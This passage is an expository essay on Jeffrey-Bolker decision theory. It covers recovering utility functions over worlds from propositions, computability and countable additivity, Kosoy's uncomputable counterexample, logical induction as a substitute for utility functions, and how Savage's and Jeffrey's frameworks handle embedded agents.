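Demski compared this approach to two bodies of work. One is situation semantics, a theory of meaning that Jon Barwise and John Perry developed in the 1980s. It interprets sentences using situations, such as one kitchen on one evening, instead of whole possible worlds. A situation leaves most questions open, as Jeffrey's propositions do. The comparison is loose, though, because on many versions of the theory, what goes on in the kitchen doesn't make it true that Peru either has frost or doesn't, whereas every proposition in a Boolean algebra implies this.

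The other comparison, with pointless topology, is closer than Demski's brief mention suggests. Topologists usually treat a space as a set of points and a region as a set of some of those points. In pointless topology they start with the regions and then ask whether the space has any points. A point must be either inside or outside each region, and if it is inside a union of regions, even an infinite union, it must be inside at least one of them.

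The dial from the previous section has no such points. Suppose there were one at position 0.3. It would be outside every region that keeps some distance from 0.3. But the union of those regions is the whole dial except position 0.3, and this counts as the same region as the whole dial because a single position has zero length. The point would therefore be inside the union but outside every region that makes it up. The same argument rules out a point at any other position, and a similar one works for every complete atomless algebra.

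Demski wanted to start with propositions because he thought that an agent can have beliefs about whatever it can think about. An agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so neither has to be defined in terms of the other. "There is a table in the kitchen" can have its own desirability without a list of every arrangement of quarks that would make a table. If the agent also considers some arrangement of quarks, the desirability of the table must be the weighted average of its desirability with that arrangement and without it. This requirement applies equally to both kinds of proposition. He also found it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

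### Building worlds out of propositions

We can construct worlds even if we start with only propositions. A set of propositions is consistent if no finite number of its members contradict one another, and maximal if, for every proposition in the algebra, it contains either that proposition or its negation. A maximal consistent set settles everything the agent can consider, so it can serve as a world.

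Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that every Boolean algebra has enough maximal consistent sets to represent all its propositions. We represent each proposition by the collection of maximal consistent sets that contain it. "And" then becomes intersection, "or" becomes union, "not" becomes complement, and different propositions have different collections. This works for atomless algebras too. In the dial example, at least one maximal consistent set contains every region surrounding 0.3. The argument against points does not exclude this set, because Stone required only that any finite number of its propositions be consistent together. No proposition in the algebra is equivalent to the whole set, so the algebra remains atomless.

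Stone's construction can give the wrong result for infinite disjunctions. In the late 1940s, Lynn Loomis and Roman Sikorski showed that if an algebra is closed under countable disjunctions, we can represent its propositions by sets of points and those disjunctions by unions, provided that we ignore differences that belong to a suitable class of negligible sets. On the dial, the negligible sets are those of zero length. Broome presents Jeffrey's theory with worlds from the start. He treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds and notes that an atomless algebra can't contain a set with just one world.

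Demski said in a comment that he had heard of a way to construct worlds from propositions using ultrafilters, but that he had not found it and nobody had explained it to him. An ultrafilter is a maximal consistent set of propositions, so he had probably heard of some version of Stone's construction. He described it as very non-constructive, which is right in general, because the proof that ultrafilters exist uses a form of the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to find one.

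We can construct worlds more concretely if a countable list of questions generates the algebra, as one would expect for an agent that thinks in finite sentences. A world is then an infinite string of yes-or-no answers. For the dial, we can ask whether the pointer is in the upper half, then whether it is in the upper half of what remains, and so on. The answers are the binary digits of the pointer's position. Demski used strings like these to represent worlds in the reductive view, but with questions about basic physics rather than whatever the agent can ask.

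### The utility of a single world

To recover a utility function, we also need a number for each world. In his notes for the symposium, Bolker explained how to find it. He started with the standard case, where we already have a utility function u on points. There, v(A) is the integral of u over A, which adds up the utilities of the points in A, weighted by probability. He then observed that u is the Radon-Nikodym derivative of v with respect to P, so anyone who knows v and P can work out u.

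We can think of this derivative as a density. Suppose a geologist knows the mass and volume of every piece of a rock, however small. She can divide mass by volume to get the average density of each piece, and she can find the density at a spot by taking smaller and smaller pieces around it. Here v corresponds to mass, P to volume, the desirability of a proposition to the average density of a piece, and the utility of a world to the density at a spot.

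The Radon-Nikodym theorem guarantees that this density exists if v and P are additive over infinite sequences of incompatible propositions, if v is finite, and if v is 0 wherever P is 0. Bolker's theory meets these conditions, the last one because only the contradiction has probability 0.

Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 1, the pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere, and the agent values each position at the number shown there, so that u(x) = x. For the interval from a to b,

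P([a, b]) = b − a and v([a, b]) = ∫ₐᵇ x dx = (b² − a²)/2,

and therefore U([a, b]) = (a + b)/2. The desirability of an interval is its midpoint.

Suppose we know only the desirabilities and want to find the utility of 0.3. The first answer about 0.3 puts it in the lower half of the dial, which has desirability 0.25. The next answers narrow the interval to [0.25, 0.5], [0.25, 0.375], [0.25, 0.3125] and [0.28125, 0.3125], which have desirabilities of 0.375, 0.3125, 0.28125 and about 0.297. The sequence converges to the utility, 0.3. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, the same procedure works in any algebra that a countable list of questions generates. The desirabilities of more and more detailed descriptions of a world converge to its utility, except perhaps for a set of worlds whose total probability is zero.

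The exception is unavoidable. If we change u(0.3) from 0.3 to a million, the integral over every interval stays the same, because a single position has probability zero. Every desirability therefore stays the same too, so the desirabilities determine u only up to sets of probability zero. This is hardly a loss, since an agent that started with a utility function over worlds and maximized its expectation would also ignore such a change.

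A more serious limitation comes from Bolker's uniqueness theorem. Suppose we keep v but replace P with P' = v + P/2, which meets the theorem's conditions. The new utility function is u'(x) = x/(x + 0.5), and an interval with midpoint m now has desirability m/(m + 0.5). This is higher for higher midpoints, so the agent ranks intervals as before. But the probability that the pointer stops in the upper half is now 0.625 instead of 0.5. The step from 0 to 0.5 was originally worth as much as the step from 0.5 to 1, but is now worth three times as much. We can recover a utility function over worlds only after choosing a probability function, and the agent's preferences may not determine which one to choose.

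This bears on a dispute in welfare economics that Broome discusses. Supporters of the "ex post" approach want a government's choices to reflect citizens' preferences about final outcomes, but not necessarily their beliefs about what is likely. Broome argued that this is impossible in Bolker's theory because no proposition has a desirability independent of belief, although he conceded that complete worlds are plausible candidates for outcomes. The recovered function u gives each world a value that stays the same when the agent updates on evidence. But a government that knows only citizens' preferences usually can't identify their u without also settling their probabilities. Broome's conclusion therefore largely holds, but because preferences don't usually determine a unique u, not because the algebra lacks atoms.

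Herrmann says people sometimes oversell the philosophical significance of atomlessness, since one can recover a utility function on possible worlds. He cites a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, as an example. The entry observes that Jeffrey's theory does not distinguish desirability from expected desirability, and that the different ways for a proposition to be true need not be ultimate outcomes but can themselves be uncertain prospects. Demski made much the same point as the entry. Herrmann adds that Jeffrey himself wrote down a utility function on possible worlds in his 1977 note on preference. In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision*, published a year later, Jeffrey defined a model of his theory as a pair (u, P), where u is a function on an underlying set of points, and U(E) is the expected value of u given E.

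Herrmann is right about the mathematics, but his criticism of the encyclopedia seems a little harsh. Steele and Stefánsson claim only that Jeffrey's formula doesn't need ultimate outcomes, which is true. But it would be a mistake to infer from this that no utility function on ultimate outcomes underlies the agent's desirabilities.

### Countable additivity

The density argument assumed that v and P are countably additive. For P, this means that if there is one proposition for each whole number and no two are compatible, the probability of their infinite disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. In the comments, Demski said that Jeffrey-Bolker theory doesn't require this, which he counted as an advantage. If propositions are sets of worlds, he argued, "it happens some day" is the set of worlds where it happens on one day or another, so its probability must be the sum of infinitely many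 others. An agent can't enforce this rule by adjusting finitely many beliefs.

He was right about the desirability rule, which concerns only two propositions at a time, but not about Bolker's axioms. When Herrmann states Bolker's existence theorem, he defines a measure as countably additive and derives a version of the averaging formula for countable partitions. Countable additivity follows from the continuity condition, as the example of the drought shows.

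Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to "the drought ends some day" and 0.4 to "it never ends". Its probability for "it ends within n days" rises towards 0.4 as n increases, but never exceeds it. Finite additivity allows this. The agent in effect gives probability 0.2 to the drought's ending some day but on no particular day. Let the end of the drought be worth 10 whenever it comes, and an endless drought −10.

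Let Eₙ be "the drought ends within n days or never ends". Its desirability is at most (0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 10)/0.8 = 0. Eₙ covers more possibilities as n increases, and the disjunction of all the Eₙ is the tautology, which has desirability 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Let C be any proposition with desirability 1. The agent ranks the tautology above C and below "the drought ends some day", so by continuity it must also rank Eₙ above C from some n onwards. It never does, so its preferences violate Bolker's axioms. The argument generalizes to any agent that is not indifferent between all propositions.

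Dropping the continuity condition and keeping only finite additivity would not get rid of worlds. If the desirabilities are bounded, we can extend P and v from the propositions to Stone's maximal consistent sets, where both become countably additive, and then take the derivative as before. The extra 0.2 goes to worlds in which the drought ends some day, but not on day 1, day 2, or any other numbered day. Stone's construction includes such worlds because any finite set of these claims is consistent. The agent still has a utility function over worlds, although most people would call some of those worlds impossible.

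The algebra can also be simpler. Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) examines which conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a representation like Jeffrey's. Bolker's conditions on the algebra are not necessary, as the gardener's table showed. Fishburn reports, in a review of theories of subjective expected utility, that Domotor axiomatized a version with a finite set of states. An algebra over finitely many states has smallest propositions, so it is not atomless, and countable additivity adds nothing to finite additivity there. Domotor's work also involves finitely additive measures and a non-Archimedean extension of the real numbers, which includes infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Such numbers can represent rankings that ordinary real numbers cannot.

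### Which worlds, and who has to evaluate them?

Going from worlds to propositions is easier. We start with a probability and a utility function over worlds, and treat sets of worlds as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of probability zero. We then define a proposition's desirability as the expected utility given that it is true. The result satisfies Bolker's axioms as long as the expectation is finite and no proposition is too specific to divide. If a proposition is too specific, we can divide it by adding a coin toss, as Steele and Stefánsson suggest in defence of atomlessness. Demski mentioned Domotor's generalization as another way to avoid this restriction.

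The two approaches therefore represent largely the same preferences. If an agent's desirabilities are bounded, some utility function over worlds would give it the same preferences among propositions. If people have coherent expectations about propositions, as Demski found easy to believe, they also have utility functions in this sense, even if their brains don't compute them.

Excluding worlds altogether would require giving up Boolean algebra. Bolker's notes include a challenge to find something useful or interesting in a decision theory whose propositions correspond to subspaces of a Hilbert space, as in quantum mechanics. Stone's theorem doesn't apply to such propositions. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that, in three or more dimensions, one can't label every such proposition true or false so that exactly one in each complete set of mutually exclusive alternatives is true.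 Such a theory would have no worlds to recover, but Jeffrey's propositions obey ordinary logic.

Still, the worlds we recover from an agent's propositions need not be the physical configurations of the reductive view. Suppose an agent can consider both tables and quarks but has not worked out how they are related. Its algebra may combine a complete description of the quarks in the kitchen with either "there is a table" or "there is no table". Both combinations then belong to recovered worlds, with their own utilities. A strict reductionist would say that at most one of them is possible. Herrmann thinks that the worlds in Bayesian models in general should represent what the agent itself considers possible, even if that includes logical impossibilities it has not yet noticed.

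Demski's answer to the domain question differs most from reductive utility on this point. The reductionist's utility function has to identify tables from a description that contains only quarks, whereas a recovered world already specifies whether there is a table. Demski is right that an agent need not value things by way of physics, but that is compatible with describing the agent with a utility function over worlds, as long as those worlds are recovered from the agent's own events.

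The approaches also differ in what the agent has to specify. In Jeffrey's theory the gardener can start with her 8 for covered seedlings and frost, without deriving it from the utilities of worlds. If she later thinks of hail, she needs desirabilities for frost with hail and frost without it that average to 8, and she can stop there. The function u, which may not even be computable, is the limit of a refinement process she never has to complete.

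## Can an agent evaluate propositions when it cannot evaluate worlds?

Suppose an agent has a button that it can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day the agent does so, and never pressing it is worth −10. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* takes this example from the procrastination paradox and uses it to argue against reductive utility's requirement that the utility function be computable. The preferences are easy to state, but no program can compute the utility of a whole history. Demski argued that the agent can still work out what it needs, because it only has to evaluate propositions.

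### Why a computable utility function must be continuous

We can write a history as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. Pressing on the fourth day gives 0001000..., and never pressing gives 0000....

Suppose a program computes the agent's utility. Given 0000... and a margin of error of 1, it has to print a number between −11 and −9. By the time it halts, it has read only finitely many digits, say the first thousand. If we instead give it the history in which the agent first presses on day 1,001, it reads the same thousand digits and prints the same number, but the correct utility is 10. So no program can compute this utility function.

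The same reasoning restricts every computable utility function. If two histories agree on all the digits that the program reads before answering with margin ε, their utilities differ by at most 2ε. The function is therefore continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have utilities as close together as we like. For any given margin, there is also a fixed day past which the program never reads, whatever the history, so it can print only finitely many answers. A computable utility function on such histories is therefore bounded. Boundedness excludes the St. Petersburg gamble and the unbounded desirabilities that would make an agent's probabilities unique in Bolker's theory.

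Demski conceded that a defender of reductive utility might welcome this result, since it prevents the paradox from arising. The button preferences could also be replaced with computable ones. For example, pressing could be worth 10 only if it happens within the first thousand days, or pressing on day *n* could be worth 20/*n* − 10, which falls towards −10 as *n* grows. But the original agent doesn't care about meeting a deadline or being prompt, as an agent with these preferences would.

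Whether a utility function is computable also depends on what a history records. If we add a digit at the front of the string to record whether the agent ever presses the button, a program needs to read only that digit. The reductive view doesn't allow the extra digit, because its worlds record only the answers to basic physical questions. The worlds we recover from an agent's propositions do include an answer to "does it ever press?", if the agent can ask this. But some of these worlds are strange, as in the drought example, because the agent presses the button some day but on no numbered day.

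### Updating without evaluating a history

To put numbers on Demski's reply, let the probability that the agent never presses be 1/2, and let the probability that it first presses on day *n* be (1/2) × 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose three days pass without a press. The probability of a first press after day 3 was 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, and the probability of no press at all was 8/16. The agent's new probability that it will ever press is therefore 1/9, and the desirability of its situation is

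1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × (−10) ≈ −7.8.

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

The desirabilities converge to −10, the utility of the history in which the agent never presses. The agent doesn't have to reach that limit or examine a complete history, because each row takes only a short calculation.

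An agent with these preferences would press immediately, because pressing today has desirability 10 and waiting has less. Demski offered the example only to show that an agent can update a discontinuous preference coherently. He acknowledged that one could do the same calculation with worlds in ordinary probability theory. The example therefore supports working with expectations, but not Jeffrey's axioms in particular.

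### A program that may never halt

The calculation was easy because we gave the agent a probability of 1/2 for never pressing. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents for AI alignment, asked how often an agent will be in that position. In a review posted under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she described a case in which it is not.

A fair coin generates a random computer program, one binary digit at a time, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A particular program of *k* digits then has probability 2⁻ᵏ. A machine runs the program and presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps.

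The agent can compute the probability of any finite stretch of this history. A program can read at most *n* of its own digits in *n* steps, so the agent can run every program of up to *n* digits for *n* steps and add up the probabilities of those that halt. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the total probability of all programs that halt. This number is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which is uncomputable.

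To see why, suppose we could compute Ω as accurately as we liked, and we want to know whether a certain program of *k* digits ever halts. We run all programs side by side until the total probability of those that have halted is less than 2⁻ᵏ below Ω. If our program is still running, it will never halt, because halting would add 2⁻ᵏ and take the total above Ω. This method would tell us, for any program, whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. By running programs we can find lower bounds that rise towards Ω, but we can't tell in general how far below Ω they are.

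The desirability of letting the machine run is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too, and it remains so after any number of days without a press. If someone offers the agent a sure outcome worth *x* in place of the machine, the agent should accept whenever *x* is greater than 20Ω − 10, but no program gives the right answer for every *x*.

Kosoy's example shows that evaluating propositions doesn't always let an agent avoid uncomputable utilities. Even when the probability of every finite stretch of history is computable and the utility function can be stated in one sentence, the desirability of a proposition can be uncomputable. The method still works in some cases, and the example doesn't contradict Demski's more modest point that an agent may be able to act on its expectations even if the underlying utility function is uncomputable.

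The counterexample also depends on countable additivity, which Bolker's axioms imply but the desirability rule alone does not. Suppose an agent keeps only the rule and finds a ten-bit program that obviously loops forever. It then knows that Ω is at most 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999, and can adopt that number as its probability that the machine will ever press the button. All its later probabilities are computable and coherent in the finitely additive sense. The agent assigns the excess over Ω to worlds in which the program halts, but not after any numbered step. Its answer is computable, but it can go on expecting a press however many days pass without one.

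### Are discontinuous utilities worth having?

Kosoy was also not convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. She would rather understand the simplest non-trivial case thoroughly before generalizing, and she thinks researchers do not yet understand rational agents that well even for computable utilities. In a comment exchange with Demski, she called discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, and pointed out that an agent with one may have no optimal policy.

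The original button example has optimal policies, since pressing on any day is as good as pressing on any other. But suppose pressing on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n*, and never pressing is still worth −10. Pressing on day 1 gives 9, on day 2 gives 9.5 and on day 100 gives 9.99. Each day is better than the one before, so there is no best day to press, and an agent that always waits for a better day never presses and gets −10, the worst outcome. An optimal policy always exists if utility is continuous and the agent has finitely many options each day.

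Demski replied that an agent can aim for bounded loss instead of optimality. In the modified example, no policy can do better than 10, so an agent that presses on day 100 loses at most 0.01. He wanted to allow as wide a range of coherent preferences as possible, to avoid excluding some that people have. This is a reasonable concern. For example, someone who wants a species never to die out has a discontinuous preference, because no finite stretch of history guarantees that it will survive forever.

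But a bound on loss has to apply to what the agent does, not just to what it plans. An agent could decide every morning to press the button in a hundred days. Each plan is within 0.01 of the best possible result, but if the agent keeps postponing, it never presses the button and ends up with −10. Demski accepted that there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever. He suggested relying on human judgment, so that a system counts as misaligned if people looking at it would tell it to press the button now. He also said that bounds of this kind are harder to get for utility than for belief, and that he had not yet begun to test his hunch that the wider class of preferences would help.

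### Logical omniscience

Suppose the agent in Kosoy's example learns which program the coin produced. If it is still uncertain whether the program halts, its uncertainty is about logic. Probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If A entails B, a coherent agent must consider B at least as probable as A, even if nobody has noticed the entailment. If A and B are logically equivalent, they have the same probability and desirability in an algebra where equivalent sentences express the same proposition. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience.

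*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that the demand is extreme even for simple arithmetic. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" entails that it is a 7, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives an example with money at stake. Someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only need to say "181 and 457", and facts you already know entail that this answer is correct. An ideal agent would collect the money, but most people would not.

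Even if an agent sees all the logical relations, it is hard to keep its probabilities and utilities coherent. The same chapter describes a robot that needs both for fifty logically independent propositions and everything it can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". The robot can't work out the probability or utility of "A and B" from those of A and B alone. Without further assumptions, it needs both numbers for every maximally specific combination of the fifty propositions, and there are 2⁵⁰ of these, or about 1.1 quadrillion. An agent can therefore evaluate a handful of propositions without considering worlds, but to be coherent over all their combinations, it has to evaluate something much like worlds.

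If the robot cares about only twenty of the fifty propositions, it needs only 2²⁰ utilities, and if the values of those twenty add up, it needs only forty. Assumptions of probabilistic independence reduce the number of probabilities in a similar way. But these reductions depend on how accurate the assumptions are, and they don't help with the factors of 82,717.

Herrmann replies that the charge of logical omniscience begs the question by assuming that worlds must be metaphysically possible. On his view, worlds are whatever the agent considers possible, so the agent's algebra can include propositions about any logical fact it is unsure of. Someone who hasn't yet multiplied 181 by 457 may consider both a world in which the product is 82,717 and a world in which it isn't. When she finishes the multiplication, she rules out the second world, just as she would rule out frost after looking at a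 thermometer. Herrmann credits versions of this idea to Ian Hacking, Barton Lipman and others, and his own account of deliberation treats computation as a way of learning.

This removes the demand to know all of mathematics, but the agent must still be coherent over the possibilities it does recognize, which can already be too much with fifty propositions. The proposal also gives no rule for what probability the agent should assign to a logical claim before settling it. Someone who is wrongly 99 per cent sure that 181 × 457 is not 82,717 can be perfectly coherent over the possibilities she recognizes. Herrmann sets aside agents with limited computing power, although he says that a full account of agency in nature would have to include them. Garrabrant and colleagues started from this gap.

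### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and revises them each day. Meanwhile, a slower process proves theorems. On day *n*, for example, it may list every sentence provable from the axioms of arithmetic in at most *n* characters. The reasoner should assign good probabilities to sentences before the slower process settles them.

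The reasoner's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.5, it must buy or sell shares in that sentence for 50 cents.

A trader is a strategy for this market that uses the history of prices, including today's, to determine how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day. The size of its trades must vary continuously with the prices. The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" shows why. A trader should buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, the market would have no stable price. If its trades vary continuously, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

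We value a trader's holdings on day *n* in every world that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth across all these worlds and days has a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk, and it gains 50 cents every day after that.

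A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this indefinitely.

A market is called a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some power of *n*. The criterion relaxes the requirement in a traditional argument for the laws of probability, which says that a rational agent should not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A bookmaker who knows a logical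 fact that the agent doesn't know can always construct such bets, so only a logically omniscient agent can be safe from them all. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against traders with limited computing power.

They prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem-proving process. Roughly, their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and finds prices at which it has no reason to trade. These prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. They can also become accurate well before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. The reasoner learns to be nearly certain by day *n* that the output for input *n* will be one of these, even if running the program would take far longer than *n* days. And if the digits of π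 are as hard to predict as they seem, the reasoner's probability that the *n*th digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent.

### Expectations in place of a utility function

The reasoner can also estimate quantities that it can't compute. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, even if it gives no way to find that number. For example, "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false" is a logically uncertain variable.

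For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expectation at precision *k* is the average of the prices of the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/*k*", "X > 2/*k*" and so on, up to "X > (*k* − 1)/*k*". If *k* is 4 and the prices are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.6. The definition uses "greater than" sentences because a reasoner that hasn't yet realized that X has only one value might give high prices to several separate intervals, and a sum over those intervals could exceed 1. The precision increases by one each day, and the expectations converge.

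In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposed replacing the utility function with a logically uncertain variable. The agent could then update its expectations in any way that didn't make them too easy to exploit. In the button example, let X be 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise, and let utility be 20X − 10. If the agent's probability today that it will ever press the button is 0.7, its expected utility is about 4. The agent needs only that probability to estimate its utility, even though no program can compute X from a history.

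Demski gave only a brief sketch, noting that other setups were possible and that he hoped to be more technical in a later post. One could recover something like Jeffrey's desirabilities by defining the desirability of a proposition as the expectation of the variable X at prices conditional on that proposition. This looks feasible, since Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence yields another logical inductor, with the sentence as an extra axiom. But somebody still has to write the formula for X, which is easy for a button and much harder for diamonds, and the logical induction criterion doesn't help with it. Kosoy concluded in a review that Demski had not shown that logical induction could do what he wanted.

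The guarantees are also weak for an agent that has to act. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, is not a method for making decisions, and has properties that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if we set all its prices on day 23 to zero, so an agent that has to make its most important decision that day can't rely on the criterion to guarantee good prices.

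Demski himself pointed out that an agent based on logical induction may procrastinate forever when waiting has a real benefit. Suppose pressing the button is worth 5 until a certain program halts and 10 after that, while never pressing is still worth −10. Each morning the agent compares pressing now with waiting for the program to halt. The program never halts, but the agent's axioms are too weak to prove this. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of a sentence the axioms can't refute never converges to zero. Suppose the price of "the program halts" settles at 0.9. A trader can't exploit this by selling shares in the sentence, because there is always a consistent world in which the sentence is true and the trader loses money. Waiting then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, which is more than 5, so the agent waits every day and ends up with −10.

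An agent with countably additive probabilities that also started at 0.9 would eventually press. Its confidence that the program will halt would fall towards zero as the steps went by, as in the table above, and once it fell below 0.75, pressing would beat waiting. But Kosoy's example shows that such probabilities can be uncomputable. The logical inductor always has a price it can compute, but it may never stop expecting a program to halt when the program will run forever. Demski compared this belief to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number and which the axioms of arithmetic can't rule out. He accepted that people might strongly object to a system that behaved like this, and he regarded how to give it feedback that prevents the mistake as an open alignment problem.

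## Does the theory suit an agent that is part of its world?

An agent that is part of its world has to treat its own acts, beliefs and hardware as parts of that world. Jeffrey's theory seems well suited to this because it treats acts as propositions like any others. This advantage is easiest to judge by comparison with the main alternative, Leonard Savage's theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which is still the core theory of decision in economics.

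### States, consequences and acts

Savage's theory has three kinds of object. A state is a way things might be in the part of the world that the agent can't control. A consequence is something good or bad that may come about. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. The agent has beliefs about states, desires for consequences and preferences among acts. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine one probability function on the states and a utility function on the consequences that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The agent then prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility.

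For the gardener, the states are frost and no frost. One of Savage's axioms implies that a consequence is equally good in whatever state it occurs, so its description must include everything that affects its value. "Covered seedlings" is incomplete, because covered seedlings are worth 8 with frost and 9 without. Her consequences are therefore the four cells of her original table, each of which combines an act with the weather.

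Savage's theorem also requires her to have preferences over every function from states to consequences, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. Two states and four consequences give 4² = 16 functions. Only two of these are the acts she is considering. Two others, covering the seedlings only if frost comes and covering them only if it doesn't, would require her to know the weather in advance. The remaining twelve are contradictory. One, for example, yields "covered seedlings with frost" on a night without frost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem gets worse as the consequences get more detailed, although the axioms are plausible only if the consequences are detailed. The number of functions also grows quickly, reaching ten billion with ten states and ten consequences.

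Savage needs these functions to measure belief. To find out whether the gardener thinks frost is more likely than a rise in the price of tomatoes, he asks whether she would rather win a prize if frost comes or if the price rises. So there must be an act that yields the prize if frost comes and nothing otherwise, and another that does the same for the price rise. If there are such acts for every event and every prize, her preferences determine her probabilities completely, which they usually don't in Jeffrey's theory.

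Jeffrey objected to a similar method in Frank Ramsey's earlier theory. Suppose a gamble brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. To take the gamble seriously, an agent would have to entertain what Jeffrey called "alarming and bizarre hypotheses" about whoever is offering it. She would have to change her mind about what causes wars and weather, which would change the probabilities that Ramsey wanted to measure. This objection is strong if the aim is to describe what an actual agent believes, but it matters less to someone who uses Savage's acts only as a device for calculation.

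### Richness and austerity

Herrmann turned this complaint into one of two tests for a theory of agents that see themselves as part of nature. The richness test requires the model to include all of the agent's reasoning, including its reasoning about itself, and requires the agent to have the same kinds of attitude to propositions about itself as to any others. The austerity test requires the model to contain nothing that the agent considers impossible, so a gardener who thinks there may be angels can have angels in her model. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) presents the two tests to LessWrong readers as a way to make some of the requirements of embedded agency precise.

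Savage's framework leaves out too much about the agent and also requires her to rank too many acts. She has no probabilities for her own acts and assigns no desirability to states, although a gardener can hope for a night without frost. The framework leaves out how she comes to believe that an act is available. If she learned that she could start a war by tossing a coin, her whole picture of the world would change, but the model does not represent that change. She must rank even acts that she is certain nobody could perform, because the rectangular field includes every function from states to outcomes.

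A commenter on the 2025 post replied that Savage's framework can be rich if its states need not be states of the outside world and its acts need not be bodily movements. The gardener's states could then include how tired she is and what she believes about frost. This works for most facts about her, but not for the choice she is making. Suppose the states also specify whether she covers the seedlings tonight. There are now four states, and the function that represents covering the seedlings must assign consequences to the states in which she leaves them bare, which makes the framework even less austere.

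Jeffrey's framework does much better. The agent's algebra can include "I cover the seedlings", "I will be less sure of frost by midnight" and "my processor will overheat if I go on thinking about this". Because the algebra is closed under "and", the agent can also consider the conjunctions of these propositions with propositions about the weather. If the agent is certain that two things never happen together, their conjunction counts as the contradiction and is left out of the preference ranking. The framework therefore lets an agent represent itself, but it doesn't specify how to make that representation accurate or fit it into limited memory.

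One dispute in the comments concerned propositions about the present moment. An agent wakes on seven successive days, each time with no memory of the earlier ones, and picks one of two envelopes in the hope of finding $100. The money's position depends on the agent's forgotten choices. For example, it might always be in the envelope the agent didn't pick the day before. If the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to "the money is in envelope 1 today" and picks envelope 1 every time, it expects to win $350 over the week, but it can win only on the first day. If it becomes confident that the money is in envelope 2 and always picks that one, the money will be in envelope 1 from the second day on. The commenter concluded that the proposition has no coherent probability, because "today" doesn't refer to a definite event.

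The authors answered that "today" can be given a precise meaning, for example by evaluating propositions at a world and a time, and they conceded that some cases may have no stable probability. Their answer seems right, and the example is weaker than it looks. If the agent tosses a coin each day to choose an envelope, 0.5 is the correct probability and the agent wins $350 on average. The instability arises because the money depends on the agent's choices. Banning "today" would also hamper ordinary decisions, since a gardener who can't consider whether frost is coming tonight can't decide whether to fetch the cover.

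Another commenter objected that an event with probability 0 may still be possible. For example, if a physical constant could have any value in some range, each exact value could have probability 0, yet one of them is the true value. Bolker's algebra contains only ranges of values, like the regions of the dial in the earlier example, and no exact values. This satisfies austerity if we exclude whatever has probability 0, as the 2025 post proposes. But an agent can surely wonder whether a constant has a particular exact value, so richness and austerity conflict here.

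### War and weather

The difference between Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions affects how an agent ranks things. Herrmann shows this by adding a windfall of a billion Canadian dollars to Jeffrey's example. Suppose that at most one of the following can happen next week:

| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.001 | −100 |
| Fine weather | 0.5 | 1 |
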